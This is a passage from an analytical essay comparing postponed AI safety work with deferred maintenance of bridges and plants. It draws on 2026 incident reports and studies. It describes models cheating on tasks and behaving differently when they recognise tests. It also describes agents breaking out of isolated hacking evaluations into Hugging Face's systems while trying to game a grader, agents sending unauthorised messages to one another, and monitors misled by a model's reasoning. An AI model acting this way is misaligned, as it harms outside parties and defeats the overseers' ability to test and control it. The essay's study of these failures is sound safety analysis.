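Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, and the evidence on whether recognising one changes their behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models showed a difference of more than 1 per cent in compliance depending on whether they thought they were being observed. But OpenAI reported in March 2026 that models' awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

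The clearest recent example is Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line stating that the task measured behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

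Anthropic's own figures also suggest that test awareness is becoming more important. Its investigators used interpretability tools on transcripts from its audits, and a judge model scored whether awareness of the test had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it had in 43 per cent of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema complains that the company says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

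Test awareness doesn't always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test didn't significantly change its score, but telling it what the test was for did. A false description of the test's purpose moved the score in the opposite direction from a true one. A model might, for instance, mistake a test of caution for a test of persistence and push on when it should stop.

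If a test makes a model look worse than it is, the developer may make some unnecessary repairs. The opposite error is more dangerous, because the developer may release a model it would otherwise have held back. It is also the error to expect if training against tests hides failures, as the engineer fears. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) gives a possible case. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to scheme, and the models then took fewer covert actions but also became more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests. The paper proposes that developers narrow their safety claims to reflect any known difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in use.

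### The warning that Anthropic's audits missed

Anthropic audits every model before release, but it admits that before the 2026 incidents these audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had already described milder forms of the same behaviour in published reports, but it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of a real network with signs of a simulated one and had no solution within the permitted systems. It has since added such a test.

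The failure seems more like HSE's partly tested valve than like a model that behaves well when it knows it is being inspected. Nobody had tested the situation in which the fault appeared, so Mythos 5 could pass the audits without recognising them as tests.

The audits gave one faint signal, which was that the version of Mythos 5 Anthropic released did slightly worse on alignment evaluations than the version it had trained to respect boundaries. The gap was easy to dismiss because it was no larger than the usual variation between the company's training runs. Building inspectors also have to judge whether a small crack matters, but they have many more past cases to compare it with.

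Monitors can catch some of what tests miss, but a model's reasoning can mislead them too. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews transcripts after the event on the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Some of the company's other safeguards, including new monitors that block actions as they happen, would have stopped the attack. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

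### Copies, logs and cheap retests

AI developers have some advantages over bridge owners. They can copy a model exactly, record everything it does and repeat a test whenever they like, often at little expense.

Anthropic's investigation used all of these. The company searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that search flagged. It found the four incidents it already knew about and nothing else as severe. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four, so even a complete record helps only if someone searches the right part.

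Anthropic also restarted its models from chosen points in the incidents, sometimes after changing the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the evidence that the network was real became clearer, and stopped only when it became unambiguous. Another model had stopped its attack on its own in the original incident but continued in most of the reruns, so its stopping was less reassuring than it had seemed. Bridge investigators can't rerun a collapse or a near miss, so they would never learn that a near miss had been lucky.

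Reruns are still simulations, so a model that treats one as fake is correct. Anthropic is cautious about its own recreations of the Mythos 5 incident for this reason. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues are less inclined to excuse the model in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which covers a separate incident at the AI Security Institute. In simulated versions of that incident, Mythos 5 often attacked people even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that this would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

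Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took users' conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. The new model suspected a test about as rarely in these conversations as in real use. The researchers then looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts predicted it in seven.

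The simulation was less accurate at predicting how often the model would misbehave. For GPT-5.4, it did better than assuming no change in only 11 of 20 categories. It predicted 1.7 cases of one kind of reward hacking per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated setting and the real one, such as tools that didn't behave as they would in use. Using conversations from the previous model alone would have thrown estimates off by a factor of about 2.5 at most. Records of what users ask may therefore stay useful through at least one change of model, but a change of tools may make a test unreliable much sooner.

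Rare failures are a bigger problem for this method. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000. In a service that gives a million replies a day, a fault just below that threshold would appear nearly 30 times a day. The main study also left out business customers and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

Having many copies of a model helps less than having many valves, because the copies share every fault in the weights. Backup equipment has a similar problem. Lundteigen and Rausand describe a system with three identical sensors, at least two of which must work. If a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables all three, these shared failures account for about 87 per cent of the chance that the system is out of order. A developer that uses one copy of a model to check another may have the same problem, though it can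 replace every copy it controls at once when it finds a fault.

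## Gradual wear and sudden harm

A fault that every copy of a model shares is fully present from the first day of use. This fits poorly with the comparison's fifth claim, that the risk of harm rises gradually while work is postponed. An owner can monitor a slowly rising risk and act later, but that plan fails if the risk starts high or jumps.

### Rising, constant and falling hazards

Engineers use a hazard rate to describe how risk changes over time. It is the chance that something fails in the next short interval, given that it has not failed yet. The rate rises for things that wear out, such as tyres. It is constant when failure has nothing to do with age, as when a stone cracks a windscreen. It falls when badly made items fail early and leave the sound ones in service.

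The chance of getting through several months without a failure comes from multiplying the monthly chances of survival, where h₁ is the hazard in the first month, h₂ in the second, and so on:

chance of no failure in n months = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

The table compares three invented devices. Each has a 56 per cent chance of failing within a year.

| Hazard | First month | Twelfth month | Chance of failing in the first four months |
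|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by one point a month | 1% | 12% | 10% |
| Constant | 6.6% | 6.6% | 24% |
| Falls by one point a month | 12% | 1% | 36% |

An owner who puts off a repair for four months therefore takes a much bigger gamble with the third device than with the first, though the two devices have the same yearly risk.

Even if the hazard is constant, the total chance of a failure grows the longer the owner waits, because every month brings another chance of one. People who say that risk is "building up" may mean only this, which is true of any gap that stays open. The fifth claim is stronger because it implies that next month will be more dangerous than this one.

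### Most aircraft parts did not wear out

Engineers once assumed that nearly all equipment follows a "bathtub curve", in which the failure rate starts high, drops to a low and steady level, and climbs again as the equipment wears out. If so, replacing or overhauling a part just before the rate climbs again should prevent most failures.

Nowlan and Heap (1978), in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, tested this assumption on components at United Airlines. They plotted hazard against age and found six patterns, which Reliable's *The Six Failure Patterns* explains. Only 4 per cent of the components followed the bathtub curve, and only 6 per cent in total showed pronounced wear-out. Another 5 per cent gradually became more likely to fail, with no age at which failures clustered. The remaining 89 per cent had no wear-out period. Even if the 5 per cent are counted, the fifth claim fits only about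 one component in nine.

These figures describe one airline's parts, but later studies had similar results. According to Reliable, NASA compared the United Airlines work with a Swedish study from 1973 and a US Navy study from 1982, and put age-related failures at 8 to 23 per cent. Reliabilityweb's *US Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data* reports that only 3 or 4 per cent of equipment in each of the three studies followed the bathtub curve. However, the airline maintained its parts, so its figures may understate how unmaintained equipment ages.

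Nowlan and Heap also found that an overhaul could make a reliable machine less reliable, because taking it apart and rebuilding it brings back the early failures. Replacing an AI model may have a similar effect. Most of the new model's faults are undiscovered at launch, and users and attackers probably find many of them in the first few weeks. If the failure rate does fall after that, a developer that postpones tests until after the launch leaves the model untested when it is most likely to fail. This pattern is a guess based on how launches tend to go, and not on measured failure rates.

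### The Fern Hollow Bridge

Rusting steel is among the minority of things that wear out. The Fern Hollow Bridge carried about 21,000 vehicles a day across a park in Pittsburgh. Early on 28 January 2022, it fell about 30 metres with a bus and four other vehicles on it. Another vehicle then drove off the broken edge. Nobody died, but two people were seriously injured.

*Collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge* (2024), a report by the US transport safety board (NTSB), traces the collapse to blocked drains. The bridge was made of weathering steel, which normally forms a layer of rust that protects the metal underneath. Water and debris collected at the bottom of the legs and stopped this layer from forming. In 2005, inspectors found a hole of about 5 by 10 centimetres in the south-west leg. By 2013 they had photographed one 28 centimetres across. From 2007 onwards, every inspection report but one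 advised the city to repair the legs. The city was supposed to do this within 24 months but never did.

The city carried out the jobs inspectors marked as most urgent, such as correcting weight-limit signs and removing a corroded light pole. The state's tracking system produced reports only on jobs in the top two of its six priority levels, and inspectors had put the leg repairs in the third.

A steel plate near the base of the south-west leg failed. Much of the plate had thinned to only about an eighth of its original thickness. Traffic crossed normally while the remaining steel could carry the load, but when the plate gave way, no other part could take over. Video from the bus shows the west end of the bridge dropping off its support within two seconds of the first visible movement. The east end began to fall half a second later.

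The inspectors' ratings gave little idea of how close the bridge was to collapse. They rated the main structure "poor" in both 2011 and 2021, a grade that doesn't mean a bridge is unsafe. They reported holes about 30 centimetres across in both 2015 and 2021, though they warned in 2020 that decay was accelerating. Engineers also miscalculated how much weight the bridge could bear. They assumed little more than half the real thickness of asphalt, used the wrong factor for the strength of the legs, and left out the local effects of the corrosion. The NTSB found that a correct calculation would have led the city to close the bridge.

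Physical neglect can therefore end as suddenly as a computer failure. The more useful contrast is how quickly the risk builds beforehand. At the Fern Hollow Bridge, it built over at least 16 years, which gave the city ample time to repair the bridge.

### How a new model can make risk jump

An isolated test environment doesn't corrode, but a more capable model may be able to escape it. Similarly, a two-metre fence that holds animals able to jump 1.9 metres won't hold one that can jump 2.1. Escape goes from almost impossible to almost certain, even though the fence hasn't deteriorated.

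Risk can jump even when a model's ability improves steadily. Suppose that breaking out takes ten steps in a row, and that a model has the same chance of completing each one. At 50 per cent a step, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts, at 80 per cent about once in nine, and at 90 per cent about once in three. A developer that looked only at complete break-outs would see almost none for a long time and then many. If copies of the model can share partial results, the jump may come sooner, because no single copy has to complete all ten steps.

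The developer has one advantage over a bridge owner because it chooses when to start running a new model and can check beforehand whether the old safeguards are still strong enough. But a model's abilities also grow during training, so a check made at the start of a long run may be out of date by the end.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several models could hack, using environments that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. During the tests, agents reached systems they were not meant to, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

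The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents, which it was not supposed to do |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices some of this |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
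| 5 July | Another alert follows the failure of an internal service. Staff take the service offline and fix the weaknesses they know about |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | A further alert leads to an investigation, and OpenAI starts stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach at Hugging Face |

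Risk did build up here, but over two months instead of 16 years. OpenAI later reviewed the records of one training run behind the research model and found that the model had probed its surroundings for unintended tools more and more often. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had also risen sharply. Training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. Charting it at the time would have shown a rising hazard much like the one predicted in the fifth claim, but OpenAI charted it only after the breach.

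The research model was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, so its size would not have been a warning. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Persistence seems to have mattered a lot, because 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The main test had 198 such tasks out of 898, and some may be impossible. Agents were also more likely to join in the longer they worked. Longer runs would give them more opportunities even if the risk at any moment stayed the same, but OpenAI also found that agents often turned to more extreme methods as they went on.

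Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI partly agrees, writing that in hindsight it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the agents' messages were, although another team had seen some of them in May.

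OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research for an independent analysis but limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of what staff saw and decided in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

### Was it postponed work?

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' chains of thought. They covered many of its largest reinforcement learning runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

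The lack of monitoring in these tests is the part of the incident that most resembles deferred maintenance. The monitors already existed, so nobody had to solve a scientific problem first, and monitors that only observe would not have spoiled the measurement. OpenAI hasn't explained why it didn't extend them to these tests. It may have planned to and put it off, or it may never have considered it.

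The figure of more than a day deserves some caution, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, and a monitor does well on a case its designers have already studied. An alarm also helps only if people act on it. A different tool raised an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and staff let the test continue. That was a mistake of judgement rather than postponed work, and more monitors would not necessarily have prevented it.

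Nobody had known about the weaknesses that the agents found in other companies' software, so that gap was unforeseen. But OpenAI could have foreseen that a model being tested on its ability to find such weaknesses might find one in its own containment. OpenAI writes that its controls reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time". The foreseeable gap in containment is safety debt in Wallich and Douglas's sense, though federal accountants would probably class stronger containment as an upgrade rather than deferred maintenance.

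Removing the impossible tasks might also count as postponed work. The test's creators had said that some tasks might have no solution, but OpenAI mentions checking this only as part of its investigation. Removing such tasks resembles the repairs to training environments for which Anthropic froze production in April.

### Anthropic's three incidents

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model gained unauthorised access to real systems. Four of the six affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents. The earliest was from April, but the review missed the case from January.

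Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a random check of 1,000 runs would have had a 96 per cent chance of missing all six. All six came from the test environments of one outside partner, Irregular. A search that started there would have done better, but Anthropic had no particular reason to do so.

The cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, neither of which realised that the machines had internet access. Unlike the rust at Fern Hollow, this fault didn't get worse with time. The hazard rate was roughly constant from the first misconfigured run to the last, so the total risk depended on how many runs took place before somebody checked.

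The misconfiguration came from a misunderstanding with a partner, so it was a mistake rather than postponed work. The failure to catch it is closer to deferred maintenance. Anthropic lists several checks that would have made the incidents less likely or revealed them sooner, including testing every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests. A company could have scheduled these ordinary inspections, although Anthropic doesn't say that it had planned them and put them off.

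The models' behaviour once they reached real systems was harder to foresee. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 correctly suspected that it was on the real internet, but then reasoned that it was not. An unreleased model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but by then it had already gained access. Anthropic finds it somewhat encouraging that the newest model stopped, but warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. Its later reruns of the incidents justified that caution.

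### Whether there is time to respond

Wallich and Douglas propose a rule in *Position* that fits all of these cases. People can contain a harm only if it takes longer to unfold than they need to detect it and respond:

time for the harm to unfold > time to detect it + time to respond

Reliability engineers apply a similar condition to inspections. Looking for early signs of failure is worthwhile only if there are signs to find and enough time to act on them before the failure.

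Whether the Fern Hollow Bridge collapse was sudden depends on the starting point. The harm took about two seconds from the bridge's first movement, too little time for anyone to contain it. If the count starts in 2005, when inspectors recorded holes in the bridge, the city detected the problem almost at once and had more than 16 years to respond, but never did.

The OpenAI incident followed the same pattern over a shorter period. The agents got into Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI's alert came eight days later, when the breach was over and it was too late to contain the harm. But the first unauthorised internet access was on 26 May, which gave OpenAI 46 days to act before the breach, and one of its teams noticed the problem near the start of that period. For most of that time, the company needed a decision more than better detection.

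OpenAI has since changed how it makes that decision. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. With a day's warning, that should leave plenty of time. The company wants severe cases to eventually trigger a shutdown automatically.

One of Anthropic's incidents left much less time to respond. Software that Mythos 5 put online was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it before another organisation's automatic checks removed it. Anthropic learned of this only during its July review. Inspecting the logs daily would have been too late, and even a 30-minute response might not have protected every system.

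Detection time includes the interval between checks. Inspectors visited Fern Hollow every two years and later every year, which was often enough to follow corrosion. The agents at OpenAI went from regaining internet access to entering Hugging Face's systems in three days, so a weekly review could have missed the whole sequence. Some safety work therefore has to run continuously, and postponing it even briefly removes all its protection.

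Responding is harder still when the harm spreads from one company to another. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 20 July the two companies discovered that they might be investigating the same event. Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, argues that frontier developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect coordination of this kind. Everyone benefits from a better joint response, but only the few who build it pay for it, so developers spend too little on it. Mengesha proposes that they borrow from nuclear safety and pandemic planning by agreeing on shared procedures in advance and telling one another how they would respond to particular warning signs.

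### Slow change and fast harm

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect most of AI's effects to arrive slowly. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity, which factories took decades to use fully. Organisations have to change how they work before a new technology has much effect, and they are especially slow to rely on it where mistakes are dangerous. If that is right, society will usually have time to notice harm and correct it, and the rule's left-hand side will be large.

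Others think the worst harm could come too fast to correct. Researchers at MIRI argue that a system far more capable than people could do something irreversible before anyone responded, so its developers would get no second attempt. OpenAI doesn't go that far, but it calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" about loss of control and wants safeguards that work as fast as the agents do.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because they often concern different harms. Job losses and growing dependence on AI may well take years. A break-in takes days or hours and doesn't depend on adoption, so slow adoption gives little protection against that kind of harm. The research model got out of an internal test and into Hugging Face's systems, although OpenAI had never offered it to customers.

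The remaining disagreement is over whether fast harm can also be very large. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly point out that ordinary security measures would have stopped much of what happened in July, and that the companies could repair the breach, though it was serious. MIRI's researchers could answer that OpenAI failed to notice for eight days, while its agents moved on from Hugging Face and gained control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

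The agents' aims limit what either side can conclude from the incident. They were trying to cheat on a test, and most of them already had the correct answers. They kept breaking into systems because they wrongly believed that the automatic grader would also check how they had found those answers. It is unknown how much damage agents with a more harmful goal could have done in the same eight days.

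## What postponement saves: money, computing power and time

The comparison's sixth claim is that postponing safety work saves the decision-maker money now. Postponing maintenance plainly saves a building's owner large sums. An AI developer also gains by postponing safety work, though it often saves more time than money. It can save computing power too. OpenAI already had monitors that might have caught its agents in July, but running them on more tests would have used computing power that could have gone to other research.

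### Upkeep as a budget line

In 1990, a National Research Council committee recommended that owners of large groups of public buildings spend 2 to 4 per cent of the buildings' replacement value, excluding land and major infrastructure, on routine maintenance and repair each year. The committee meant this range for owners who had no more specific information on which to base a budget. A university whose buildings would cost $1 billion to replace would budget $20 million to $40 million a year. If it spent only $10 million, it would free at least $10 million for teaching and research, and it could do the same the following year.

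Many owners spend less than the guideline. In a later National Academies study, federal agencies reported receiving under 2 per cent a year. An owner with a backlog has to spend more than the guideline until it clears the overdue work, so the university will have to spend at least part of this year's savings later.

Upkeep is an easy target for a manager who has to cut costs, because it is a large yearly expense and usually nothing breaks immediately after the cut.

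### What companies do when money is short

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, tested whether companies that are short of money neglect safety. They matched US government records of injuries at individual workplaces from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of the companies that owned the workplaces, then looked at how injuries changed as the owner's finances changed. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries the next year were higher by 5.6 per cent of the average rate. For injuries serious enough to keep somebody off work, the figure was 6.5 per cent.

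A badly run company might have both more debt and more accidents, without the debt causing the accidents. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore studied three events that changed companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax break on profits brought home from abroad, the start of the financial crisis in 2007 and 2008, and large swings in the price of oil. For each, they compared workplaces whose owners had gained or lost cash with similar workplaces whose owners had not. They estimate that raising a company's cash flow by one standard deviation would cut its injury rate by 8.4 to 11.9 per cent.

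The evidence is somewhat mixed. In the ordinary yearly data, the link between cash flow and injuries disappeared once Cohn and Wardlaw controlled for lasting differences between workplaces. An earlier study with a small sample found that companies with more debt committed fewer safety violations. But the three events affected largely different companies and gave broadly consistent results, which would be unlikely if money had no effect. Earlier studies of airlines also found that serious accidents were more common at carriers with thin profit margins.

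Cohn and Wardlaw suggest that safety spending is vulnerable because it pays off slowly and because serious accidents are rare, so managers struggle to show that it did any good. Both reasons apply to AI developers. Hesse and Bartha want an analogy to have this kind of shared cause, so the sixth claim is more than a surface likeness.

Investigators traced the March 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people and injured 180, partly to budget cuts. BP acquired the refinery in its 1999 merger with Amoco, and BP's chief executive soon ordered a 25 per cent cut in fixed spending across the company's refineries. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting by Amoco and BP had left the plant "vulnerable to a catastrophe". Its chair, Carolyn Merritt, said that the 25 per cent cut had reduced the refinery's maintenance spending (Oil & Gas Journal, *Federal probe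 cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*). According to Cohn and Wardlaw, the board also blamed a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve.

BP disagreed. EHS Today's *CSB* quotes a spokesperson saying that the company's own investigation had not identified budget decisions as a root cause. About five years passed between the cuts and the explosion, and many other decisions could have contributed. But Merritt said that audits BP commissioned from 2002 onwards had found preventive maintenance lacking, and that executives in London had seen them. So BP knew about the neglect for some time before the explosion, whether or not the cuts helped cause it.

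### Where an AI developer's money goes

Anthropic's costs became public in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares on the stock market. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of the year. Operating costs were therefore about $17 billion. Compute and infrastructure made up roughly 53 per cent of that, and salaries and all other expenses made up the rest.

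Most of the compute spending seems to go to research. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for developing future models. Together, these exceed EconoTimes' total, so the articles probably define "compute" differently.

EconoTimes gives no separate figure for safety work. Cohn and Wardlaw had the same problem in older industries, where companies don't generally track their spending on workplace safety. The closest figure for an AI developer is the 1 to 2 per cent of OpenAI's computing power that its Superalignment team reportedly received, which covers one team's research rather than all the company's safety work.

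Skipping an evaluation saves a developer little money relative to its spending. An evaluation costing $5 million would have been about 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's operating costs for the half-year, and 100 of them would have been about 3 per cent. A university, by contrast, can save enough by neglecting its roofs to pay for a new department.

### The price of two weeks

What the developer does gain is time. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $46 billion a year. Suppose that a slightly larger developer earns $50 billion a year and is about to launch a product that will bring in a tenth of that, or $5 billion a year. If it delays the launch by two weeks to finish a test, it postpones sales worth:

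$5 billion × 14 ÷ 365 ≈ $190 million

That is nearly 40 times what the developer would spend on a $5 million test.

How much a developer loses by postponing sales depends on what customers do in the meantime. If they keep paying for the old model, the developer may lose very little. If every sale arrives two weeks late, it loses the return it could have earned on the money, which at 10 per cent a year is a little under $20 million. The loss is much larger if customers sign up with a rival, or if the next model arrives on its original date, so that this one is on sale for two fewer weeks. The developer then permanently loses most of the $190 million, minus the cost of the computing that would have served those customers.

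Postponing a test saves time only if the launch would otherwise have to wait for it. A developer that runs its evaluations while engineers are still finishing the product may lose no time. OpenAI tried something like this with GPT-4o when it held dry runs before the final week. The temptation to postpone is greatest with tests that take a long time and can't begin until the model is finished, as is the case for much of the testing that matters for long-running agents.

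The break-even rule for postponing work weighs the saving against the expected harm. It left out the revenue from launching sooner, which changes the result a lot. If a $5 million job will cost the same next year, postponing it for a year saves less than $500,000 in interest. Skipping that job to launch sooner could be worth tens or hundreds of times as much.

### Safety work that needs many processors

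Some safety work is expensive even when it delays nothing. Monitoring is the main example, because it has to run whenever the model does. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the activity being monitored, though the share varies widely between tasks. On that estimate, a developer that spends $100 million running models in research would spend about $20 million more on monitoring them.

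Monitoring is much closer to building maintenance than a one-off evaluation is. It is a large, continuing expense that comes out of the developer's biggest budget, and a manager who reduced it would see the benefit immediately. The sixth claim therefore applies quite literally to monitoring, but for most evaluations it needs to be reworded to be about time.

Even a company with money can't always get more processors quickly. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of its Astra model had strained its capacity. A company that is turning away paying customers has an obvious commercial use for every processor it assigns to monitoring or safety research. The Superalignment team faced a version of this problem when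 OpenAI's leaders refused its requests for chips. Owners of physical structures face it less often, since a city that repaints a bridge isn't taking the paint from another department.

### Bills that arrive whether or not a model launches

Anthropic has promised to buy far more computing than it now uses. Kahn reports at least $475 billion of future purchases from cloud companies, much of which Anthropic will owe even if its customers use very little. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts total commitments for compute and infrastructure at $542 billion to $567 billion. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reported that an earlier draft of the filing listed $518 billion in commitments that the company largely couldn't cancel. Some of the contracts last 20 years.

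Forlini also describes Anthropic's five-year leases for new data centres, with rent of $125.2 billion before interest, and up to $42 billion of potential financing from the chip company Broadcom. Many of Anthropic's customers, however, can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. According to the filing, the company must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

Bills of this size don't by themselves make delay more expensive. Suppose a developer owes $20 billion a year for processors. It will pay about $770 million over any two weeks, whether it spends those weeks launching, testing or waiting. A company with plenty of cash could therefore ignore the bill when deciding whether to finish a test.

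Fixed payments make delay more expensive when cash might run short. Losing two weeks of sales could then force the company to borrow on bad terms, sell shares cheaply or break the conditions of a loan. Research on older industries suggests that safety suffers in this situation. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplaces became more dangerous when companies broke the terms of their loans, because lenders gained more control and pressed for lower costs. Wardlaw told Canadian Occupational Safety (*Debt linked to workplace injuries*) that companies with cash problems often keep up their debt payments at the expense of things whose value is long-term or harder to measure.

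Anthropic doesn't look like such a company yet. Its operating loss was small for a company of its size, and it has been taking in about two dollars for each dollar it spends on computing. The danger would come if growth slowed, as forecast in the filing, after the company had made commitments based on faster growth.

A prospectus can show that a company is under financial pressure, but it can't show that the pressure affected a decision about a particular test. An outsider would need something like the internal documents that the Chemical Safety Board used at Texas City. In the case of GPT-4o, the reported reason for the hurry was a launch date that OpenAI's leaders wanted to meet, which is evidence about the value of time, not about debt. The idea that compute commitments have caused a developer to skip a specific test is therefore an inference from how companies in other industries behave.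 The concern is reasonable, but it shouldn't be presented as something that has happened.

### Rivals and outsiders

Competition is one reason two weeks can matter so much. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's argument that six weeks is a "very substantial" delay in a race where American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer with a three-month lead loses half of it by waiting six weeks while its rivals continue. If they all waited, it would keep its lead, and most of the disadvantage of waiting would disappear.

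Each AI developer may prefer that everyone test for longer but still rush its own tests, because it can't be sure the others will wait. Much public maintenance doesn't face this competitive pressure. A city that closes a bridge for a month annoys drivers but doesn't lose them to a competitor. Refineries and airlines are a better comparison on this point because they do have competitors.

Agreeing to wait together is difficult for AI developers. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman told staff in September about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with other developers. Siddiqui adds that the developers may struggle to agree. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also wants coordination among developers, but says that some useful kinds are legally challenging and would need government support.

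Competition can also push the other way. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that a commercial "race to the bottom" is very real, but thinks developers also compete to look responsible. When people turn down another company's job offer because of some good practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell that company why, and he says the company soon becomes more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since researchers are scarce and many of them care about safety. But Amodei is describing his own company's recruitment, and the pressure works only on practices that job candidates can see, such as a chatbot's published safety policy. Candidates usually can't see how many days somebody cut from a test.

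Companies have even less incentive to do safety work when the harm falls on outsiders. A company with a dangerous workplace bears some of the cost itself, because it loses working time and may have to offer higher wages to attract staff. Cohn and Wardlaw found that an injury rate one standard deviation higher went with a 6.1 per cent lower company value, although they can't rule out other explanations. Hugging Face, by contrast, wasn't paid to accept the risk that OpenAI's agents would break in, and it had no say in how OpenAI isolated its tests.

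Whether a developer gains financially by skipping a safety test depends partly on how much of any resulting damage it would have to pay for. As an invented example, suppose that skipping a test earns a developer $100 million by bringing a launch forward, and that the test might prevent a disaster costing $1 billion. If the developer had to pay for the whole disaster, skipping the test would make financial sense only if the test reduced the chance of disaster by less than 10 percentage points. If it had to pay for only a fifth of the damage, that threshold would rise to 50 points, even though the danger to the public would be the same.

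Lawsuits, lost customers and new laws can return some of the cost to the developer, but a company can pay only so much. Amodei thinks the Hugging Face incident did minimal economic damage, but he worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable, equally misaligned group of agents could take control of computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a personal forecast, and much of the damage would depend on how well other companies defend themselves. If it is even roughly right, few developers could pay for the damage, so the threat of having to pay would be a weak deterrent.

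### The pauses of 2026

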